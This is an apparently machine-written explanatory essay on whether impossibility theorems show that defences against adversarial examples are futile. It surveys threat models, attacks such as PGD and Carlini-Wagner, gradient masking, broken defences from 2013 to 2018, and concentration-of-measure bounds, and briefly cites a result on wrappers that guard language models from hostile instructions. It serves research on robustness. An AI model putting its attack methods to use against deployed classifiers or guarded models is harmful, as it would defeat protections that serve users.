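# Do impossibility results for adversarial robustness mean that defences cannot work?

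## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks that classify images have this weakness, and they have proposed many defences. The best-studied are adversarial training and certified defences. In adversarial training, the developer trains a model on attacked versions of its training inputs, regenerated at each step. Certified defences come with a proof that, for particular inputs, no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer.

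From 2018 onward, theorists also published impossibility results, which are theorems that no classifier, or no defence of a given kind, can exceed some level of robustness under stated assumptions. Many rest on concentration of measure, the property of some high-dimensional distributions that almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny. These results raise the question of whether building defences is futile. They concern what anyone could ever achieve, which is different from what engineers have achieved so far. In November 2026, for example, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) still described robustness for large modern systems as "far from reach", but that is a description of progress to date.

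*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, gives a well-known example of the weakness. In the version reprinted in a radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*, an image classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers add a faint pattern, the classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference. The pattern changes each pixel value by at most 0.007 on the network's scale, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

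To find the pattern, Goodfellow and colleagues computed how the network's training loss responds to each number in the picture, then moved every number by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raised the loss. These small changes add up, as they do in a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. For a picture of 3,072 numbers, weights of size 1 and an ε of 0.031, the shift is about 95. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the sum by less than 2.

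### Threat models, budgets and CIFAR-10

An attacker with no limits could paste a gibbon over the panda, and the classifier's answer should then change. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, knows and wants. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can falsify the defender's claim. An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. Someone who writes malware, for example, wants the detector to label it harmless, not the reverse. In a white-box threat model the attacker knows everything about the model, and in a black-box one the attacker can at most send it queries. In both cases, the usual rule is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. An adaptive attack is one designed with that knowledge to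 defeat a particular defence.

Attackers, like defenders, must keep to the threat model. If a defender claims robustness to changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, a successful attack that uses a change of length 3 may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

For images, the attacker's limit is normally a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, as measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

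Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a small set of images that Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It holds 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32×32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers.

The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every one of the 3,072 values by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this budget for its public leaderboard of defended classifiers, along with a budget of 0.5 in ℓ2. The two permit quite different changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times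 the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget may instead shift a single value by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows.

Neither norm is a good model of a real attacker, who can rotate a picture, recolour it or choose a different one. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but still defend using the norms. They argue that a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones, although a classifier that withstands the small changes may still fail against realistic ones.

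### Attacks, certificates and ceilings

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that stay correctly classified under every change within the budget. It is very hard to compute because there are so many possible changes. Even if the attacker may only use whole steps of 1/255, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 possible settings at a budget of 8/255, which makes roughly 10^3,780 candidate pictures for each test image. Some methods avoid checking every candidate, but the exact problem is NP-hard, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, and exact solvers can take exponential time in the worst case. In practice, researchers bound the true figure from above and below.

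An attack searches for an allowed change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. Finding one proves that the model fails on that input, but if the attack finds none, a better search might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. The standard first test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported that their best model had 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best ordinary classifiers at the time scored close to 100% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

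A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can make the model wrong on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an input may be safe even if the method fails to prove it. At a budget of 8/255, one training method in the benchmark *CTBENCH* (2024) reached about 50% clean accuracy and 35% certified accuracy.

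For any one model, then, certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack, provided all three are measured at the same budget. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) state this ordering formally in *LiST*, yet their CIFAR-10 results include a network with 62.1% certified accuracy and 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. The figures are consistent because the certificates cover changes of ℓ2 length up to 36/255, about 0.14, while the attacks were allowed changes of up to 0.5.

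An impossibility result puts an upper bound on the robust accuracy of every possible model, including models that nobody has built. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use the term intrinsic robustness for the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with a given clean error could reach on a given data distribution. An attack on one model does not limit this maximum, because another model may do better. A certificate does bear on it, because the maximum must be at least as high as the accuracy certified. Suppose a model has a certified accuracy of 35% at 8/255 on a test set of 10,000 images, where the sampling error is about one percentage point. A theorem that puts the maximum at 20% for the same data and perturbation budget must then rest on an assumption that the data violate. This conclusion holds only if the theorem and the certificate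 count errors in the same way, and often they do not.

### Two ways to count an error

Benchmarks such as RobustBench count an adversarial error when the prediction on the changed picture differs from the label of the original picture. Several of the theorems instead compare the prediction with the true label of the changed picture. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature by this choice. Write h for the classifier, c for the truth, x for the original input and x′ for the changed one. An error means h(x′) ≠ c(x) under the original-label definition and h(x′) ≠ c(x′) under the true-label definition. The two agree when no change within the budget alters the true label, since then c(x′) = c(x). Some papers, including *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, count any change in the prediction as an error, h(x′) ≠ h(x). All three definitions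 agree if the true label stays the same and the classifier is right about x.

The definitions can give different results even for a perfect classifier, where h equals c everywhere. Such a classifier has no adversarial examples under the true-label definition, whatever the budget, because it makes no errors. Under the original-label definition, it has one wherever the true label changes within the budget, as it might for a picture on the border between cat and dog.

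Diochnos and colleagues also studied a class of simple logical rules for which the choice of definition makes a large difference to measured robustness. For example, the inputs might be many on–off switches set at random, where the correct answer is "yes" when two particular switches are on. The classifier, however, has learned to answer "yes" only when those two and eighteen others are all on. If the correct answer for an input is "no", an attacker must flip about ten switches to make the classifier say "yes", as the original-label definition requires. An attacker who only needs the classifier to be wrong about the changed input can flip at most two, turning on the switches that determine the correct answer while the classifier still says "no".

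The gap between the definitions should be small for photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, judge the definitions nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small changes. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same. But in a small study with human viewers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their original label, so a model is marked correct on those images only if it disagrees with people.

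### From a theorem to a verdict on a defence

The argument under test has the form "theorem T holds, so defence D cannot work." The conclusion follows only if three conditions hold, each of which can fail separately: T's assumptions hold for D's data and threat model, T's bound is strong enough to matter at the budget in use, and "work" means what T rules out.

The assumptions are usually about how the data are spread through the space of possible inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked a theorem that needs each class of images to be spread fairly thinly, with no dense clumps. They found that real image classes occupy regions whose volume shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. When they put their measurements into the formula, the lower bound on the probability that an image has an adversarial example was negative. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true but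 rules nothing out. However, when the same researchers attacked sixteen models at each resolution, some of them adversarially trained, they found that adversarial examples became easier to make as resolution rose. A theorem's conclusion can therefore be true of the models people build even when the theorem doesn't apply to them, in which case something else must explain why it is true.

The argument also fails when the proof and the defence use different threat models. For example, a proof that an attacker can always succeed with a change of Euclidean length 1 does not show that the attacker can do so with a change of at most 8/255 in ℓ∞.

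Whether a bound is strong enough depends heavily on the attacker's budget. Diochnos and colleagues considered inputs that are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of them. Under the true-label definition, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits can raise the error rate to 50%. For n = 10,000 that is 117 bits, little more than 1% of the input. If the attacker may flip only 20 bits, the same geometric argument guarantees errors on only about 2.7% of inputs, and does not rule out a classifier that withstands the attacker on the other 97%.

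People use the word "work" in at least three senses. In the strictest, a defence works only if it allows no failures. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) addresses this sense for wrappers, which are programs that sit around a language model to stop hostile instructions in its input. It proves that a wrapper which is continuous and preserves the model's usefulness cannot eliminate every failure. This matters to anyone who needs perfection, because attackers search for faults instead of sampling at random. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion, but an attacker looks for that fault deliberately. The theorem does not show, however, that many failures must remain.

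A more modest standard is few failures at a stated budget. Robust accuracy measures this, and a theorem with a numerical ceiling applies to it directly. How many failures are acceptable depends on what the attacker can choose. If a model has a true robust accuracy of 74%, an attacker given one random picture succeeds about one time in four. An attacker who can choose among ten unrelated pictures will find at least one that works about 95% of the time.

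Finally, a defence may work by requiring too much effort from the attacker. Most impossibility theorems do not rule this out, because they establish that a harmful change exists, and as Diochnos and colleagues note, finding it might still be computationally infeasible. Encryption works the same way, since the right key always exists but takes too long to find. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort, beside knowledge and constraints, as part of what defines an attacker. The danger is that any defence that slows down today's attacks could then be called a success. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. That seems right for a difference of seconds, but it is less clear for an attack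 that takes weeks of skilled work, where the answer depends on what the attacker stands to gain.

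## Defences proposed and broken, 2013 to 2018

From 2013 to 2018, researchers proposed one defence after another, and other researchers broke most of them. These failures led people to suspect that no defence can work, before there were theorems to support the idea. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, start from this record and ask whether anyone can avoid adversarial examples. The record supports a pessimistic answer only if the defences failed for a reason that would also defeat better ones.

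### The first attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choice, they searched for a change r that minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l). The first term penalises large changes, the second is small when the network outputs l, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The resulting changes made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel value was about 0.65% of the full range.

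Random noise reduced accuracy far less. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different images. An attacker can therefore build an adversarial example on one network and use it against another, which researchers call a transfer attack.

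Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached the problem from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013. They attacked support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, as well as neural networks. Their method changed the input in small steps, following the slope of the classifier's "malicious" score downward, and pulled the input back to the allowed distance whenever it moved too far from the original. They used it to get malicious PDF files past detectors, in a setting where an attacker can add content to a file but cannot easily remove any. Their results showed that the weakness was not limited to photographs or deep networks.

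### Training against a single attack

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used to make a network classify a panda as a gibbon takes a single step, so it is fast enough to run during training. They trained a network on an equal mixture of clean MNIST digits and digits freshly attacked in this way. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86% to 90%.

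The gain did not extend to stronger attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained against the one-step attack at a budget of 8/255. The network classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack, compared with 90.3% of clean images. Its accuracy was 0.0% when the attacker took seven smaller steps within the same budget.

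*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports an odd result on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where one model scored 76.6% on clean images and up to 88.7% on attacked ones. The paper's explanation is "label leaking". The one-step attack uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and the change is so predictable that the model can learn to read the label from it. The effect disappeared with multi-step attacks.

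In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that a model can lower its loss under a one-step attack without becoming robust, by curving its loss so sharply around each training image that a single step goes the wrong way. They found this in an ImageNet model trained against one-step attacks. Its gradient (the list of slopes an attacker uses to decide which way to move each pixel) was larger than an ordinary model's but a poor guide for an attack. Attacks computed on the defended model itself gave an error rate of 26.6%, while attacks transferred from a different, undefended model gave 36.3%. If the defence were sound, attacks computed without access to the defended model should not have worked better than attacks computed on it.

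### Defensive distillation and gradient masking

Defensive distillation seemed much stronger. A classifier's last layer turns one score per class into probabilities. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues divided these scores by a constant T, the temperature, during training. They trained one network this way, used its output probabilities as the training labels for a second network of the same size, and ran the second network with T set back to 1. The success rate of an existing attack dropped from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10^30, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had become less sensitive to changes in its input.

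Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the small gradients to the division of the network's scores by 100 during training. The network learns to compensate by making its scores about 100 times larger. When the division is removed after training, the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient is almost zero.

Flattening the slope of the loss does not make a classifier harder to fool. Suppose a classifier with two classes computes a single score s, answers "cat" when s is positive, and gives "cat" the probability 1/(1 + e^−s). For a cat picture with s = 2, the probability is 88%, and the loss rises by about 0.12 for each unit by which s falls. Now suppose every score is multiplied by 100. The sign of each score stays the same, so the classifier gives the same answers and the same altered pictures fool it. But the slope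 of the loss for the cat picture is now about 10^−85, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The standard attack fails because it uses that slope to decide how to alter the picture, but an attacker who knows about the multiplication can divide the scores by 100 and attack as before.

Carlini and Wagner did essentially this, with two other small adjustments, and their attack turned 96.4% of MNIST digits into a wrong digit of their choice by changing under 5% of the pixels. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation still had a slight effect. On CIFAR-10, reaching a randomly chosen wrong label took an average ℓ2 change of 0.60 on a distilled network, compared with 0.33 on an ordinary one.

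*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term gradient masking for defences that remove the gradient an attacker would use but not the adversarial examples themselves. It also describes how to get around these defences without using the target's gradient. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the target's answers, finds adversarial examples for the substitute, and uses them against the target.

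A defence can mask the gradient in other ways. It might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Moving a value from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero, although moving it from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. It might instead resize each image at random, so that a gradient computed for one size is misleading for the next.

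### The defences of ICLR 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined how common masked gradients were among defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Nine of these defences claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven of the nine relied on masked gradients.

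Their attacks get round each kind of masking. Against rounding and similar operations, the attacker runs the defence unchanged to get the model's output, but computes the gradient as if the rounding were absent or replaced by a smooth approximation. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Some defences run a long internal optimisation before classifying, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can then rewrite the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the whole optimisation.

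| Defence | Data | Budget | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each colour value into a row of on–off digits) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (flags inputs with unusual neighbours) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 5% |
| Input transformations (crop, compress or rebuild the image) | ImageNet | 0.005, ℓ2 per pixel | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off random neurons) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 0% |
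| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards a more probable one) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (swaps the image for the nearest one a generator can make) | MNIST | 0.005, ℓ2 per pixel | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (adds attacked images from an earlier model) | CIFAR-10 | 0.015, ℓ∞ | 15% |

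Attacks completely broke the defences in the first six rows. The paper that proposed random resizing had reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it tested, and had dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over the random sizes reduced accuracy to zero.

Attacks only partly broke Defense-GAN, but its 55% accuracy under attack is not good evidence of robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples among the images its generator can produce. A perfect version of the defence would pass these images to the classifier unchanged and fail. The actual version searches imperfectly for the nearest image the generator can produce, and its errors happen to disrupt the attack.

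Only the defences in the last two rows, both forms of adversarial training, remained at least as accurate under the new attacks as their developers had claimed. The cascade version's claim was modest, since ordinary adversarial training kept more than 70% accuracy at the same small budget of 0.015.

Gradient masking could even undermine adversarial training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. The new attack cut this to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model was never trained on strong adversarial examples.

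The same paper lists five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks beat multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient misses.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

Each of these should be impossible, or nearly so, when the attack is working properly, but their absence is only weak evidence that a defence does not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that researchers later came to treat the list as a sufficient test, and argue that it misses some cases of masking.

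### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The adversarial training that survived was the version of Mądry and colleagues. They began by writing down what a robust model should achieve:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x an image, y its correct label and L the loss. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as all changes of at most 8/255 in ℓ∞. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no allowed change to that image can make the model misclassify it.

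To approximate the inner maximum they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which applies the one-step attack repeatedly with smaller steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value has left the allowed range, set it back to the nearest allowed value.
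5. Repeat from the second step.

On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven attack steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with value 100 can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts that pixel at 95 and the gradient always points upward, the first six steps take it through 97, 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The seventh takes it to 109, and the projection cuts it back to 108. The developer updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, then repeats the attack on the next batch.

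PGD does not find the true maximum, so it isn't obvious that training on its output makes a model robust. For an exact attacker, a result called Danskin's theorem settles the matter. If δ* is the worst change for the current weights, then a small update that lowers the loss at x + δ* also lowers the worst-case loss. PGD finds only a local maximum, meaning the worst change within some smaller region of S. But the theorem applies equally to an attacker confined to that region, so the update still makes progress there. The next time the same image comes up, PGD starts from a new random point and may find a different weak spot. (The theorem assumes a smoother loss than these networks have, which Mądry and colleagues expect to matter little in practice.)

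This argument leaves open whether much worse changes lie elsewhere in S. To look for them, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. A typical run therefore found a change about as damaging as any this kind of search could find, though an isolated worse point could still exist. The contrast with one-step training suggests that the inner search can be inexact as long as training can't easily make it miss much more damaging changes.

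The resulting CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. An ordinarily trained network of the same size had 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% under the same attack. Mądry and colleagues called their result significant but "far from satisfactory". Very small networks trained against PGD learned to give the same answer for every image.

Mądry and colleagues did much better on MNIST, with 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack at a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less impressive than it looks because MNIST digits are almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness, a shortcut with no obvious equivalent for colour photographs. The network had learned something close to this rounding, since its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, all of which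 cut off faint values.

### Thirteen more defences

After 2018, developers tested their defences more seriously. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences that came with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from major conferences. All thirteen lost a substantial part of their claimed accuracy, and most were no more robust than a baseline model.

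Breaking the thirteen defences required no new techniques. Developers had often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. Others had the attack maximise a quantity that didn't correspond to fooling the model, so even a perfect search would have failed. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those the developers had tried, but no single attack broke all thirteen.

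The k-winners-take-all defence masked gradients on purpose. It keeps only the k largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals are kept, so the output jumps abruptly and the gradient is useless. The attackers had to smooth out these jumps or work without the gradient, as with the defences of 2018.

### What the broken defences show

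The claim that no defence can work covers every possible model, so a count of failed defences supports it only if those defences are a fair sample of what is possible. The nine ICLR defences were not a fair sample. Seven shared a flaw, so their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, and the two that held up shared a different method. The thirteen later defences are a better sample because Tramèr and colleagues chose them for variety and reported every one they selected, but standard adversarial training was not among them. Tramèr and colleagues also say that some of the techniques they broke may still have merit in another form.

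Weak testing would produce a long list of broken defences even if good ones existed. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 ideas for a defence work, and that developers publish every idea that passes their own tests. If all 5 good ideas and half of the 95 bad ones pass, about nine in ten published defences will later be broken. The record of 2013 to 2018 looks much like this, so it can't show whether robust classifiers are impossible or merely rare.

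There is also reason to think that robust models can exist. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, including one that stays constant around each training image. They add that training may not find such a network. The network could also be wrong about new images, and whether it is depends partly on the shape of the data.

The record justifies distrust of any new defence. Seven of nine defences failed, and then thirteen of thirteen, so high accuracy under standard attacks is very little evidence that a new one works. The burden is on its developer to explain why a better attack would fail too. The same caution applies to adversarial training. Its 47% accuracy was only against the best attack of 2018, and training against ℓ∞ changes gave limited protection against other kinds. Still, the attacks of that year cut the accuracy of six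 of the other eight defences to below 10%, and later versions of adversarial training have scored far higher. A general reason for every defence to fail would have to explain that difference and also cover classifiers that nobody has trained. Shafahi and colleagues looked for such a reason in the geometry of high-dimensional space.

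## Theorems that adversarial examples are unavoidable, 2018 to 2019

Five papers from 2018 gave a geometric reason why defences fail. Each proves that, for data of a certain kind, small changes can fool every classifier, or every classifier that makes any errors. The proofs do not depend on the classifier's design or training, so they would also cover defences that nobody has invented yet. All five use concentration of measure, which is easiest to see on a sphere.

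### A sphere in 3,072 dimensions

A random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/n. With n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, a typical coordinate is about 0.018. If one coordinate is the height above the equator, the poles are at heights 1 and −1, but a typical point is only about 0.018 above or below the equator. Almost all of the surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, wherever the poles are.

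In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin use Markov's inequality to turn this observation into a guarantee. Under the inequality, a quantity that is never negative has a probability of at most 1/k of reaching k times its average. The squared height averages 1/n, so the fraction of points with a squared height of 1/√n or more is at most 1/√n. For n = 3,072, at least 98% of the surface is within 0.134 of the equator's height. Sharper methods give a much thinner band.

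Suppose a classifier labels the northern hemisphere of a sphere "cat" and the southern hemisphere "dog". In high dimensions, nearly every point is close to one with the other label. The ε-expansion of a region is the set of all points within a distance ε of it. On an ordinary globe, expanding the northern hemisphere by a tenth of the radius (about 640 km on Earth) covers 55% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the same expansion covers all but at most 1.3 parts in ten million.

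Real classifiers have more irregular borders than an equator, which makes them more vulnerable. By the isoperimetric inequality, the hemisphere has the smallest expansion of all regions that cover half the sphere. A region in many scattered pieces has more border, so expanding it takes in more new points. Almost every point on the sphere is therefore close to any region that covers half of it.

### The proof for the sphere

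Shafahi and colleagues apply this to a problem with several classes, each with its own distribution over the sphere. Choose a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere. (At most one class can have more than half.) Let V_c be the highest density of class c relative to an even spread, so that V_c is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole sphere and 10 for one spread evenly over a tenth of it. Their theorem is that a random member of class c is either misclassified or within ε of a point with a different predicted label, with a probability of at least

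1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

Here ε is a distance along the surface. The proof has four steps:

1. The classifier labels at most half the sphere c, so the region where it gives other answers covers at least half.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of that other region covers at least as much as the ε-expansion of a hemisphere. A known bound puts this at 1 − δ or more, where δ = √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).
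3. A member of class c is safe only if the classifier labels it c and also labels every point within ε of it c. Safe points therefore lie outside the expansion, and cover at most δ of the sphere.
4. Class c is nowhere more than V_c times as dense as an even spread, so at most V_c · δ of its members are safe.

The theorem uses the original-label definition of an error, so it applies even to a perfect classifier.

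With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, δ is about 1.3×10⁻⁷. If ten classes each filled a tenth of the sphere evenly, at most about one member in 750,000 would be safe, whatever the defence. But the bound is vacuous once V_c passes about 7.4 million, which does not require extreme clumping in this many dimensions. If the members of a class are all positive in the same 23 coordinates, they occupy at most one part in 2²³ of the sphere, so V_c is at least 8.4 million. Pictures have no negative values, so scaling them to length 1 would put them all in the same 1/2^3,072 of the sphere, which makes V_c greater than 10^924.

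An ε of 0.1 also allows the attacker a large perturbation, a tenth of the input's length. An evenly mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 27.7, so the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is only 1.8% of it. At an ε of 0.018, the bound guarantees nothing once V_c passes about 2.6, which excludes even ten classes that share the sphere evenly.

### Pictures as points in a cube

Shafahi and colleagues present the sphere as a warm-up, since real pictures do not lie on one. A picture whose n values run from 0 to 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. They prove a similar theorem there by relating the cube to a Gaussian distribution, for which a sharp isoperimetric inequality is also known. Let U_c be the peak density of class c, with 1 again meaning an even spread over the whole cube. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the probability that a random member of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example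 is at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The published formula has exp(−2πε²) instead, which would be a stronger guarantee, but the last step of its derivation drops a factor of ½. The inequality it starts from supports only the weaker version given here.

At the usual budget of 0.5, this bound is vacuous once U_c exceeds about 7. The published formula gives a limit of about 15, and solving the starting inequality exactly gives 9.5. The differences hardly matter, because a class exceeds all three limits if the same four of the 3,072 values in each of its images never rise above the middle of their range. Such a class fits in a sixteenth of the cube, so its density must reach at least 16 somewhere. Neighbouring values in photographs tend to rise and fall together, which confines a class to a far smaller part of the cube.

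The guarantee can disappear even with a larger budget. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate their paper with changes of ℓ2 length 10 to ImageNet photographs. At the common size of 224×224 pixels, such a photograph has 150,528 values. If about 460 of those values stay in one half of their range, the guarantee disappears at this budget.

For ℓ∞ budgets the cube theorem gives the same formula. At 8/255 the bound is vacuous even for a class spread evenly over the whole cube, where it guarantees a probability of at least minus four. With inputs spread evenly over the cube, no theorem about all classifiers could guarantee that an attacker with this budget succeeds on more than about 6% of them. This is because a classifier that only checks whether one particular value is above one half keeps its answer on about 94% of inputs, since changing the other 3,071 values has no effect. Shafahi and colleagues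 also note that such examples make their ℓ∞ bound nearly tight.

They do offer a better ℓ∞ bound for classes to which the classifier assigns only a small share f_c of the cube:

1 − U_c · Q(α + √(2π) · ε)

Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z, and α is the number for which Q(α) = f_c. With a budget of 8/255 and an f_c of 0.1, the bound is 91.3% for a class spread evenly over the whole cube. But the classifier already gets 90% of that class wrong without an attack, because it assigns the label c to only a tenth of the cube, so the attack adds 1.3 percentage points.

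If a class exactly fills its own tenth of the cube, a classifier could label all of it correctly, yet the bound guarantees adversarial examples for at least 13% of its members. For a class that fills its own thousandth of the cube, the figure is nearly a quarter. These bounds limit robust accuracy at a budget people use, but they are sensitive to how much of its assigned region the class fills. If a class fills only half of the tenth that the classifier assigns to it, U_c doubles to 20 and the bound is vacuous again.

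### Classifiers that make some errors

The other theorems start from different assumptions, and several place no limit on a classifier that makes no errors. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the artificial task of deciding which of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on. They proved that if a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p.

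In 500 dimensions, if the error rate is 1%, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises that limit only to 0.23. One of the paper's networks made no errors on 20 million random test points, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

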